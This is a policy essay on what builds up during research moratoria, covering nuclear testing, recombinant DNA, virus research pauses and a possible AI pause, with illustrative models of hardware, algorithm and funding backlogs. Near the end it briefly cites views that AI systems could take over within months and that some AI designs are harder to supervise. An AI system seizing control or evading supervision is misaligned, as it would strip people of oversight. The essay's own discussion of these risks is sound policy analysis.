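The United States resumed testing at about its 1958 pace but did not make up for the tests it had missed. It averaged 6.8 tests a month from mid-September 1961 to the end of 1962, compared with 6.4 in 1958. Its total for 1959 to 1962 was about a third of what the 1958 pace would have produced, and lower than its total for the four years before the halt.

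The number of tests does not show how much weapons improved. Few American experts expected a large advance. In July 1961 Bradbury and his colleague Carson Mark predicted that new tests might double the yield per pound of large weapons and make small ones somewhat more efficient. A panel of scientists told Kennedy in August that the United States had no urgent technical need to resume testing. Edward Teller and others at Livermore, the second weapons laboratory, disagreed, arguing that the United States could not develop some entirely new types of weapon without tests.

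The 50-megaton bomb looks most like a jump in capability, but whether a country built a bomb that large depended mostly on whether it wanted one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An unearthly spectacle* (2021) recounts that the United States had already tested a 10-megaton device in 1952 and a 15-megaton one in March 1954. Four months after the second test, Teller told a secret meeting that far larger bombs were possible. According to Time's *The Atom*, Kennedy called the Soviet test "a political rather than a military act" and said the United States could build such a bomb whenever it wished. Kennedy had an obvious reason to play down the test, but many American military thinkers also saw little use for a weapon of that size.

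So the tests of 1961 and 1962 probably did not make weapons more advanced than uninterrupted testing would have. This is hard to confirm, because censors removed most of the results for individual devices from the public version of Ogle's history. But four colleagues who finished the book after he died say that most of the weapons tested at Christmas Island performed admirably. Designers had evidently made progress without explosions, and a few months of testing were enough to confirm it.

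Some of the weapon designs that accumulated during the moratorium were flawed. The laboratories had certified some weapons for military use without testing them. Robert Thorn, deputy director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1985 that later tests showed some of these designs were sound and others were not. Ogle's colleagues go further and claim that without new tests, a large part of the American stockpile would have been in serious trouble by the mid-1960s. All of them were defending nuclear testing against a proposed ban, so they had reason to stress the failures. But if they are even partly right, a backlog of untested designs is worth less than it appears, because nobody knows which designs work.

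### Fallout and hurried launches

Large explosions in the air lift radioactive material high into the atmosphere, and it falls over the whole world for years afterwards. Average annual exposure to this fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, roughly a twentieth of the exposure from natural sources. If the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, at the commonly assumed rate of 5% per sievert, that one year's exposure would eventually kill about 18,000 people in a world population of 3.2 billion. This estimate is rough, and some of the fallout came from tests before the moratorium. The increase would be too small to detect in health statistics because cancer is so common.

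The backlog argument holds only if the speed of the burst caused the harm, and for worldwide fallout it mostly did not. Total fallout depends on how much explosive power countries release in the air, regardless of whether they do it over sixteen months or four years. If the Soviet Union only made up for the tests it had missed, a steady programme would have produced a similar amount of fallout, some of it earlier.

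Haste is a better explanation for the failures at Johnston Island, the Pacific site where the United States launched nuclear warheads on missiles in 1962 to study high-altitude explosions. Kennedy wanted to finish quickly, and a scientific panel was still changing the experiments late in the preparations. In June a missile carrying the warhead for a test called Starfish exploded 59 seconds after launch and scattered debris over the island. Investigators found that extra packages attached to the missile had diverted hot exhaust gas onto its tail. Another test, Bluegill, succeeded only on the fourth attempt.

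Before the Starfish test, the physicist Conrad Longmire had advised that its effect on the Earth's radiation belts would be minor, if detectable at all. The successful explosion that July created a new radiation belt, which damaged several satellites. Scientists testing at a slower pace might have made the same mistake, since nobody had exploded so powerful a bomb at that height. But a steadier programme would probably have started with a smaller bomb.

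Testing in Nevada became safer after the moratorium. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, nearly all the tests there before the moratorium released radioactivity that instruments detected outside the site, while most of those from 15 September 1961 onwards did not. This was because most of the later tests took place underground. During the halt, Americans had come to believe that the public would not accept more tests in the atmosphere, and they had dug tunnels under cover of other programmes.

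### The treaty of 1963

Supporters of the moratorium can answer that alarm at the burst helped produce a lasting limit on testing. On 3 September 1961, two days after the first Soviet explosion, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that produced fallout. The ban would have needed no inspectors, because existing instruments could detect such tests. The Soviet government ignored the offer, but on 5 August 1963 it signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space and avoided the old dispute about inspecting underground explosions.

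The timing suggests that the burst of tests helped bring about the limited ban, but it was not the only cause. Kennedy had already raised a limited ban with Macmillan in early August 1961, before anyone had resumed testing. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then gave both sides a strong reason to reduce tension. They had also just tested many of the designs that had been waiting, so they gave up less by accepting a ban than they would have in 1961.

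The moratorium itself may have contributed more directly. American scientists used the time to develop satellites and ground instruments for detecting distant nuclear explosions, and Moore describes extensive British work on detection as well. This safety work remained useful after the pause ended.

The treaty reduced fallout much more than it slowed the development of weapons. The United States carried out 47 tests in 1963 and 45 in 1964, all but a few of them underground, compared with an average of 36 a year from 1955 to 1958.

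### Staying ready to test

The Soviet resumption led the Joint Chiefs of Staff to insist, before the Senate approved the treaty, that the United States stay ready to resume the kinds of test it was giving up. The Air Force kept special aircraft for this purpose and held exercises with the laboratories. As a return to atmospheric testing began to seem less likely, funding and interest declined, and the readiness programme effectively ended in 1975. By 1985, Ogle's colleagues wrote, there was almost no one left with the relevant experience.

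They concluded that a country can respond quickly only if its experts have useful related work during a halt. In 1978 the laboratories' supporters won a presidential decision that any complete test ban must be temporary and must allow very small nuclear explosions in Nevada. Such a policy can make a moratorium safer to enter because it reduces what a rival can gain by breaking the agreement. It also preserves the skilled workforce needed for a sudden burst of tests, so testing can resume more abruptly when the moratorium ends.

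The present halt has lasted much longer. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996, when countries began signing a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. That treaty has never entered into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In an October 2025 review, the Arms Control Association listed North Korea's September 2017 test as the most recent by any country. The United States still maintains a programme for resuming underground tests, and weapons scientists now have far better computers than Bradbury's staff had. But few of the people who conducted the last American tests can still be at work, so testing might resume more slowly than in 1961, even with more untested designs waiting.

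## Genetic engineering after the moratorium of 1974

In 1974 biologists stopped some of their own experiments to work out rules for resuming them, whereas the nuclear test moratorium had ended without any agreement on how testing should resume. The experiments used recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources, often different species. A bacterium that receives such DNA copies it each time it divides, and may also make the protein the DNA codes for, such as human insulin.

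### The call to defer two kinds of experiment

The concern that led to the moratorium began with a plan by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to join bacterial genes to those of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971 a biologist at another laboratory telephoned to warn him that the bacteria used in such work also live in the human gut. Berg postponed part of the experiment. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a much easier way to join DNA, and scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. The Academy asked Berg to lead the study (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

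In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or in other viruses. For experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully. All other work could continue, although Heninger's survey for AI Impacts describes the moratorium as a ban on every recombinant DNA experiment.

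The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. Their letter had no legal force, but every scientist observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Compliance was probably easier because the field was small and most of its money came from a few public agencies.

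### The vote at Asilomar

About 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether the moratorium should end. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to lift the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. Others thought the proposals were too weak, especially for viruses.

On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists about their legal liability if someone fell ill. One lawyer suggested that the secretary of labor might get the final say over their experiments. Fredrickson, who became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that July, believes the lawyers made the scientists more determined to agree on their own rules.

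The next morning an overwhelming majority voted to resume work with appropriate safeguards. Four or five people opposed the full statement, including Watson and Cohen, who had signed the letter that began the moratorium. Cohen said he could not support a text without seeing its wording. A day later a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. Even if the potential for progress had grown at its normal speed throughout (*r* = 1 in the model), the backlog could not have exceeded seven months of progress in the two deferred kinds of experiment. Asilomar matters more as an example of a pause that ends with conditions. The pause gave people time to write rules for the resumed work, and those rules could be loosened as evidence came in.

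### Containment matched to estimated risk

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) proposed that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They expected their first estimates to be poor, so they wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk and continued to defer a few, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

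In June 1976, the NIH issued *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, which replaced the Asilomar statement with stricter rules and defined four levels of physical containment. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes these levels.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
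| P2 | Additional precautions, such as safety cabinets for some steps |
| P3 | Air that flows inwards throughout the laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that staff reach into through built-in gloves, with further barriers around them |

The guidelines also required biological containment, which meant using microbes that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. At the lowest of three levels, scientists could use the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The second level required a weakened strain, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside. The highest level also required animal tests to confirm that the strain was safe. The guidelines set a level of both physical and biological containment for each type of experiment they permitted.

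The estimates behind these requirements were partly guesswork. Berg and colleagues recommended stronger containment for DNA from mammals, especially primates, than for DNA from cold-blooded animals because mammalian DNA was more likely to contain viruses that could infect people, though nobody had measured how much more likely.

Some of the rules were good laboratory hygiene, worth having whether or not recombinant DNA posed any special danger. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling dangerous microbes. They worked with viruses on open benches and drew liquids into pipettes by mouth. The Asilomar statement banned eating, drinking and smoking in the laboratory even for the safest experiments, and banned mouth pipetting at the next level of risk.

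The NIH could enforce its guidelines only on institutions that received its money. Other federal agencies adopted them for their own grants, and most companies chose to comply. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

The moratorium had also alarmed people outside science. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all work at the P3 and P4 containment levels at Harvard and MIT. The scientists who called for the first moratorium had not planned on a second one. The council appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of its members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions.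 The council agreed in February 1977, so the local halt, like the first moratorium, ended with conditions on the research.

### How the rules were loosened

In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the standard strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Yet the NIH did not relax its guidelines until December 1978. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee and wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, thinks the main problem was that the 1976 guidelines contained no clear procedure for revising them, so any proposed change looked like an attempt to break the rules. Congress also seemed ready to create a new regulator, which may have made officials more cautious.

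The December 1978 version of the NIH guidelines included a procedure for revising them. Anyone could propose a change, the NIH published the proposal for comment at least 30 days before a committee meeting, and the committee then discussed it in public and voted. Revisions followed about every three months, and Johnson and Talbot describe the main ones.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, and exemption for those considered safest |
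| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with the standard strain, which about 80% of studies used |
| November 1980 | Further reductions in containment, and changes to what scientists had to report |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with the standard strain |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still binding on institutions with NIH money, with advance review for some experiments |

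This record fits only half of Heninger's explanation for why temporary restraints rarely lead to a burst. Rules replaced the moratorium, as he says, but officials removed most of them within about six years. This was probably easier because the rules were conditions attached to grants, which the NIH could change without a vote in Congress. Scientists who wanted to do the experiments also had strong influence on the committee, which was true of few other restraints in these cases.

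The moratorium ended in stages, so one of the four conditions for a dangerous backlog was missing. Safety practice did not lag either, because the rules were in place before most of the field's growth.

The committee left at least one danger for others to regulate. In June 1982 it decided not to forbid the use of recombinant DNA in biological weapons. It relied instead on the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union was secretly violating.

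### How fast the field grew

The best yearly figures come from *Government Funding of Basic and Applied Research*, by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that served Congress. The report counts the NIH-funded projects on "genetic manipulation" and those on monoclonal antibodies, which are identical antibodies that scientists obtain from a single line of cells. Producing them was another new method of the 1970s, but nobody had called a moratorium on it.

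| Fiscal year | Genetic manipulation projects | Change | Monoclonal antibody projects | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 546 | | | |
| 1979 | 847 | +55% | | |
| 1980 | 1,061 | +25% | 268 | |
| 1981 | 1,400 | +32% | 768 | +187% |
| 1982 | 1,588 | +13% | 1,274 | +66% |

Funding for genetic manipulation tripled over the same period, from $61 million to $185 million. The 55% jump in 1979 is weak evidence of catch-up growth after the first relaxation. Most of that fiscal year came after the rules changed in December 1978, but scientists must have applied for many of that year's grants before then. The figures also start in 1978, so they cannot show whether projects had been growing just as fast under the strict guidelines.

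The comparison with monoclonal antibodies makes a burst less likely. Nobody had restrained that method, yet it grew much faster than genetic manipulation in both years that can be compared in the table. It was newer and started from a smaller base, and its figure for 1980 is probably incomplete, but rapid growth clearly does not require earlier suppression. The exemption of July 1981 did not lead to a surge either. The NIH added 188 genetic manipulation projects the following year, the smallest increase in the series, although tight budgets may have held the number down.

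These counts are rough because staff classified projects by keywords, and "genetic manipulation" included some that did not use recombinant DNA. National Science Foundation spending also rose without an obvious jump. Its grants with some recombinant DNA component totalled $35.3 million over the six fiscal years to 1980, about $6 million a year, then $9.8 million in 1981 and $12.8 million in 1982.

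Nelson (2009), in *Measuring knowledge spillovers*, tracked the spread of Boyer and Cohen's method through publications, patents and licences. Citations to their 1973 paper peaked in 1977, while the strict guidelines were still in force, so the rules did not prevent other scientists from building on the method. Use did not necessarily decline after the peak, since scientists often stop citing the original paper once a technique becomes routine.

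The pattern among companies was different. Stanford University managed the patents and began to require licences from firms in 1980, and 464 firms eventually signed one. More signed in the first year than in any other, but that was because the requirement was new, so the count is a poor measure of how many firms had just begun to use the method. The number of firms with an active licence then rose along an S-shaped curve, as the adoption of a new technology often does.

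Commercial work began well before the rules were relaxed. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first company built on recombinant DNA, in 1976, the year the NIH issued its strictest guidelines. Genentech and its academic partners made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it in 1982. The moratorium and guidelines had not deterred the company's investors, although Heninger would expect a pause to drive money away.

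The commercial boom came around 1980. When Genentech first sold shares to the public in 1980, their price rose from $35 to $89 in twenty minutes. Time reported that gene-splicing companies were multiplying across the country, especially in California and between Boston and Washington. Looser rules may have encouraged investors, but patent law had also changed. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent engineered organisms, and an act of Congress that year made it easier for universities to patent the results of federally funded research.

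The conditions may even have helped companies. Manufacturers needed to grow bacteria in large quantities, but the Asilomar statement had deferred some large-scale work. Firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent their production plans to the NIH committee, which drew up safety standards for them. Fredrickson believed this helped prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory.

The growth looks like the ordinary rise of a powerful new method. Like public-key cryptography, the field had no earlier trend to return to, because scientists had first reported recombinant DNA only two years before the moratorium. There may still have been a burst among the deferred experiments, which none of these figures counts separately.

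### The dispute over whether the rules were needed

By 1983 scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot, an NIH official, reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. This could mean either that the precautions worked or that they were unnecessary.

Events after the relaxation favour the second explanation for ordinary experiments. Between 1978 and 1982 the number of NIH projects nearly tripled while the required containment fell, and no harm appeared. If the early rules had been preventing accidents, some should have followed. But officials exempted the experiments they considered safest and kept control of the rest, so the record is much weaker evidence about the most worrying ones.

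Several people who had called for caution soon wanted looser rules. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the organisers of Asilomar, complained that the NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly and that its committee was starting to look like a "ponderous" regulatory agency. In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the letter and helped to organise Asilomar, proposed with a colleague to make the guidelines voluntary and abolish all penalties for breaking them. A working group rejected this, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Johnson reported in 1982 that many people thought the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated.

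A more serious criticism is that the rules delayed the evidence needed to assess them. Fredrickson, who had issued the guidelines, wrote in his memoir that the Asilomar restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Scientists could not easily find out whether an experiment was dangerous if the rules made it very hard to do. The letter of 1974 had asked the NIH to oversee experiments on the hazards, but the agency did not adopt a full plan for assessing them until September 1979, after it had issued the safety rules.

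Defenders reply that a precaution should be judged by what people knew when they took it. Walters argues that in 1973 and 1975 people had no firm basis for estimating the harm, while the dangers of working with infectious microbes and tumour viruses were well known. He estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee together delayed the research by two or three years at most, though he does not explain how he reached this figure. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg later thought that the early caution may have contributed a good deal to the technology's success.

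The defenders have the better case on the moratorium itself, which delayed part of the field by seven months and gave scientists a reason to develop weaker strains and agree on common standards. Their case is weaker for the eighteen months after the Falmouth workshop, when the NIH kept strict rules even though experts agreed that much of the research was harmless. The risk of an accident no longer justified this delay, though maintaining public trust could justify some of it.

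The one notable violation of the rules came in 1980, when Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorisation to treat two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA. The NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years. Withholding money punished a scientist who depended on the NIH, but it would not have worked on someone with other funding.

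### The virus research pause of 2014 and the order of 2025

The United States later used research funding to impose another pause. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could be expected to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread among mammals. It also asked scientists already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. An agency could grant an exemption for a project it considered urgently necessary for public health or national security.

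Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The other eleven therefore remained stopped for the full three years, far longer than the moratorium of 1974 lasted.

The NIH lifted this pause in December 2017, also with conditions. The Department of Health and Human Services introduced a special review for projects likely to create more dangerous versions of viruses that could cause a pandemic. A panel had to consider whether the expected benefits justified the risks and whether researchers could answer the same question more safely. In 2018 the department approved two influenza projects, but the public learned of this only when a journalist reported it in early 2019. By 2021 only three projects had gone through the review.

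Three reviews in about four years hardly suggest a burst of research, but the number reflects which projects officials chose to send to the panel as well as what scientists wanted to do. Critics argued that the definition was too narrow and that risky projects were escaping review. The secrecy was also a step back from the 1970s, when the NIH committee debated its rules in public and published the record. The safety of ending the pause depended on the conditions that replaced it, and outsiders could not judge those conditions.

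In 2024 the White House announced a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. Until a new policy was ready, the order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a microbe more harmful or easier to spread. It also ended funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries whose oversight the government considered inadequate. In July 2025 the NIH suspended dozens of studies.

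The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. The scientists behind the 1974 moratorium had called for a meeting early the next year and held it on time, with a draft ready for a vote on the last morning. The 2025 order also promised rules, but it gave the scientists whose work had stopped no way to end the suspension themselves.

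## What would accumulate during a pause in AI development

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter whose signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory stopped. People have argued since then about what would happen when such a pause ended. In November 2026 one company announced that it had put off a training run, which gave the debate a small real example.

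### Why some people expected a pause to backfire

Opponents of the letter expected a pause to restrict only the largest training runs. Chip makers would keep releasing better chips, and researchers and hobbyists would keep making existing models cheaper to run. If such a pause lasted three years and a dollar bought four times as much computing power each year, the same budget would pay for a run 64 times larger at the end. If algorithms improved equally fast, the effective gain would be 4,096-fold. If the amount the richest developers were willing to spend also doubled each year, the gain would be about 32,000-fold.

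This is the most alarming version of the argument. It assumes that every input grows as though there were no pause, so *r*, the share of normal growth that survives as potential, is 1. It also assumes that the whole gain is available on the first day after the pause ends.

Opponents also worried that weaker companies could use a pause to learn what the leaders already knew, so more companies would be racing when it ended. They feared too that a limit written for language models might push researchers towards other kinds of AI. Those might be harder to supervise than language models, which do much of their reasoning in words that people can read.

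Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a related reason in 2023 for moving quickly, according to *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument is that if developers build each system as soon as the hardware allows, the most capable AI will always need a large share of the world's computing power. No single discovery could then make it possible to run thousands of copies that think thousands of times faster than people, and society would have time to adapt.

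The book's website argues against this. An AI that needs much of the world's computing power might still be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, which would soon make room for a thousand faster systems. If training a model takes more hardware than running it, the same hardware can run many copies once training ends. An overhang can therefore appear without a pause. The website's more basic objection is that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and building stronger systems sooner does not solve that problem.

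Altman later rushed to build far more computing hardware, which the website cites as evidence that the argument was an excuse. That is a fair complaint about his consistency, but the argument could still be right.

### Delay first, burst second

Supporters of a pause reply that a successful three-year pause delays any system that would have appeared in that time. They consider the burst afterwards a side effect, and argue that anyone who opposes the pause because of it has to show that it does more harm than the delay does good.

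For the backlog to be dangerous, the burst of progress after a pause also has to be faster than progress would have been without one. Suppose the last stretch before superintelligence would take two years without a pause. If developers also need two years to work through the backlog, safety researchers get just as much time with increasingly powerful models. They lose time only if developers clear the backlog faster, and the loss becomes serious if developers clear it within months.

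Stein-Perlman adds in an essay for AI Impacts that a backlog does not matter if nobody can evade the restraint or suddenly repeal it. But forbidden training runs become harder to detect as computing power becomes more plentiful, so a growing hardware overhang weakens the restraint that created it unless monitoring also improves.

### From pausing to pacing

By 2026 much of the debate was about "pacing", which means controlling the speed of AI development rather than stopping it. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, so that society could give itself more time if it chose to.

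The policy writer Anton Leicht considers a pause a blunder if development later resumes from a worse position. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) favors a pace that can rise when security is good and fall when institutions can't cope. Such a policy would avoid a sudden and full release, one of the four conditions for a dangerous backlog.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but wants development to slow down. He gives three reasons for opposing a pause, none of which concerns a backlog: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

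Lifland (2026) goes further in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, giving the AI Futures Project's view that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but Lifland thinks doing so would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China.

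The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car.

### Chips

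Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued through a three-year pause, the capacity sold each quarter would be nearly 16 times as large at the end as at the start.

Newer chips are also better suited to running AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Measuring a backlog in raw computing power may therefore understate how many AI agents a company could run as researchers when a pause ended.

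But growth is not automatic. In 2023 quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold, so the pace has already slowed considerably without any pause.

How much of this growth would continue depends on other demand for the chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of a leading laboratory's computing use. Research to make models more capable takes 64%, serving customers takes 19%, and another 2% serves customers while producing data that the company then trains on. If real laboratories divide their computing power similarly, halting capability research would end the use that accounts for about two-thirds of their demand.

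During a pause, customers could use much of the computing power that laboratories no longer needed for development. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce it. During a shortage, a drop in demand from laboratories shortens the queue for chips before it reduces production. Chip makers and data-centre builders also have contracts to fulfil, so a six-month pause would probably leave hardware growth almost unchanged.

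A long pause would be different. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Investors are paying partly for models that don't exist yet. If they expected no better models for five years, current customers alone would probably not justify spending at that rate.

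### Ideas

If the 2025 study mentioned earlier is right that caps on computing power would not dramatically slow the invention of better algorithms, researchers would keep using small experiments to find improvements throughout a pause in large training runs.

Some of those improvements would make permitted models more capable immediately, so they would not add to a backlog. Others would have to wait because, as Stein-Perlman notes, some algorithmic improvements help only at larger scales, or are the best choice only there. Researchers might suspect that a method would work in a huge training run but be unable to test it. Like the bomb designers of 1961, they would have untested designs, some of which would fail.

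Stein-Perlman doubts that researchers would become more inventive if a cap stopped them from improving models by making them larger. Staff who manage enormous training runs can't easily switch to inventing algorithms, and he asks why a laboratory that could have made faster algorithmic progress wasn't already doing so.

Concern about a backlog of ideas already affects how people design slowdowns. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) would require a company to test a new model for safety before using it in its own work. The wait would be about ten days at first and might rise to 90. The company could continue training the model during the wait. Annawang also considered blocking the next stage of training but decided against it, partly because improved algorithms would then pile up unused.

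### Money and people

Funding for AI could fall quickly during a pause. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. A company in that position has to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building, so it depends more on what lenders and investors expect. A long pause might make them cautious within months.

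Existing data centres would remain even if investors stopped paying for new ones. If a pause ended and the first new models looked profitable, investment could resume as quickly as it had stopped.

People would probably leave the field more slowly, though there is little direct evidence for this. Researchers could work on products, safety or cheaper ways to run existing models, much as American test staff found related work during the nuclear testing moratorium. A six-month pause would give students little reason to choose another subject. An open-ended pause might deter them, but the resulting shortage of researchers would take years to appear.

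Some researchers might leave sooner. Stein-Perlman argued that progress attracts talent, so a laboratory that could not build better models would be less attractive to work in. It could still offer interesting research if the pause limited only training runs, but much less if the pause halted all capability research.

### Models that can go on doing research

AI differs most from the historical cases because it can store part of a field's expertise outside people. After the Soviet ban on genetics, few people in the country knew how to use the field's ideas. A trained model is a file that a laboratory can copy and run as well after a five-year pause as before it. Chips eventually wear out, but most of those installed in the last years of a pause would still work when it ended.

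Existing models also do part of the research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). If a pause allowed these models to keep working on algorithms, they would still produce ideas even if some human researchers left.

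This makes it much easier to meet one of the four conditions, that people able to use the inputs remain. Some knowledge would still fade. Training a very large model requires practical experience, and staff who had not done it for years would make mistakes. Existing models could help them, but only with problems similar to those the models can already solve.

Existing AI models could also work on safety during a pause, for example by searching for faults in other models, testing ways of monitoring them or improving the security of data centres. Whether a pause helps safety work keep up with capabilities therefore depends partly on what companies are allowed to use these models for.

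### Three ways to design a pause

The model introduced at the start can be used to compare a limit on the largest training runs, a halt to all capability research, and a limit on chips. As before, capability normally grows by one power of ten a year, half from hardware and half from ideas. Each restraint lasts two years, during which capability would grow by two powers of ten without a restraint.

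Suppose that under a limit on training runs, hardware grows at 90% of its normal rate, because companies still need chips to serve customers. Suppose also that researchers produce new ideas at 60% of their normal rate, and that two-thirds of those ideas improve permitted models immediately, while the rest work only in larger runs.

The original example is a halt to capability research. During the halt, 60% of hardware growth and 20% of the growth in ideas continue, but nobody may use the new hardware or ideas to build a better model.

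Under a limit on chips, the stock of ideas grows at 80% of its normal rate, and developers use new ideas immediately. Chip designers continue enough work to produce 20% of normal hardware growth, but factories can't sell the results until the limit ends.

All these shares are illustrative guesses.

| Restraint | Progress during the two years | Backlog | Lasting shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the largest training runs | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
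| Halt to capability research | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Limit on chips | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The backlog figures are in orders of magnitude, so 1.1 means a thirteenfold improvement, 0.8 a sixfold one, and 0.2 less than a twofold one.

The limit on training runs would leave the largest backlog and the smallest lasting delay. It is also the easiest of the three to imagine a government adopting, so those who opposed a pause in 2023 were right to concentrate on it. It would help safety by letting researchers study each permitted model as the models gradually improved, but researchers would not see the problems that appear only in much larger models.

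The halt delays capability the longest, but gives safety researchers nothing new to examine. Enforcing it without also stopping some of their work would be difficult. The AI Futures Project points out that much research improves both safety and capability, and that companies know far more about their own projects than a regulator does. It suggests requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, to safety research and to publish nearly all the code and results. A company that used this share to improve its models would be paying the full cost of research that benefits its competitors.

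The group's simpler rule, that companies use all their computing power to serve customers, would be easier to impose within one country than across rival countries. Without preparation, an international halt might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips.

A limit on chips leaves the smallest backlog because factories need time to expand production once the limit ends. It also slows the growth of computing power for safety research. Its main weakness is that progress continues on existing hardware. If AI soon makes research on algorithms much faster, the shares in the example would be far too low, and a limit on chips might hardly slow the field.

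### A backlog in use

A backlog of computing power can consist of chips that are busy with other work. Larsen and Dean propose capping the share of computing power that a company may spend on capability research. In their second illustrative breakdown, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. If the cap were lifted, a company could move its chips back and have 3.3 times as much computing power for research, before counting any new chips. If total capacity had also grown 2.6-fold during a year under the cap, the increase would be more than eightfold.

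Contracts with customers would slow the change, but a company could still begin it much sooner than it could build a data centre. The AI Futures Project thinks the danger is greater under an international agreement, because such agreements can last longer and leave more unused potential. For an agreement between the United States and China, it proposed "mutually assured compute destruction".

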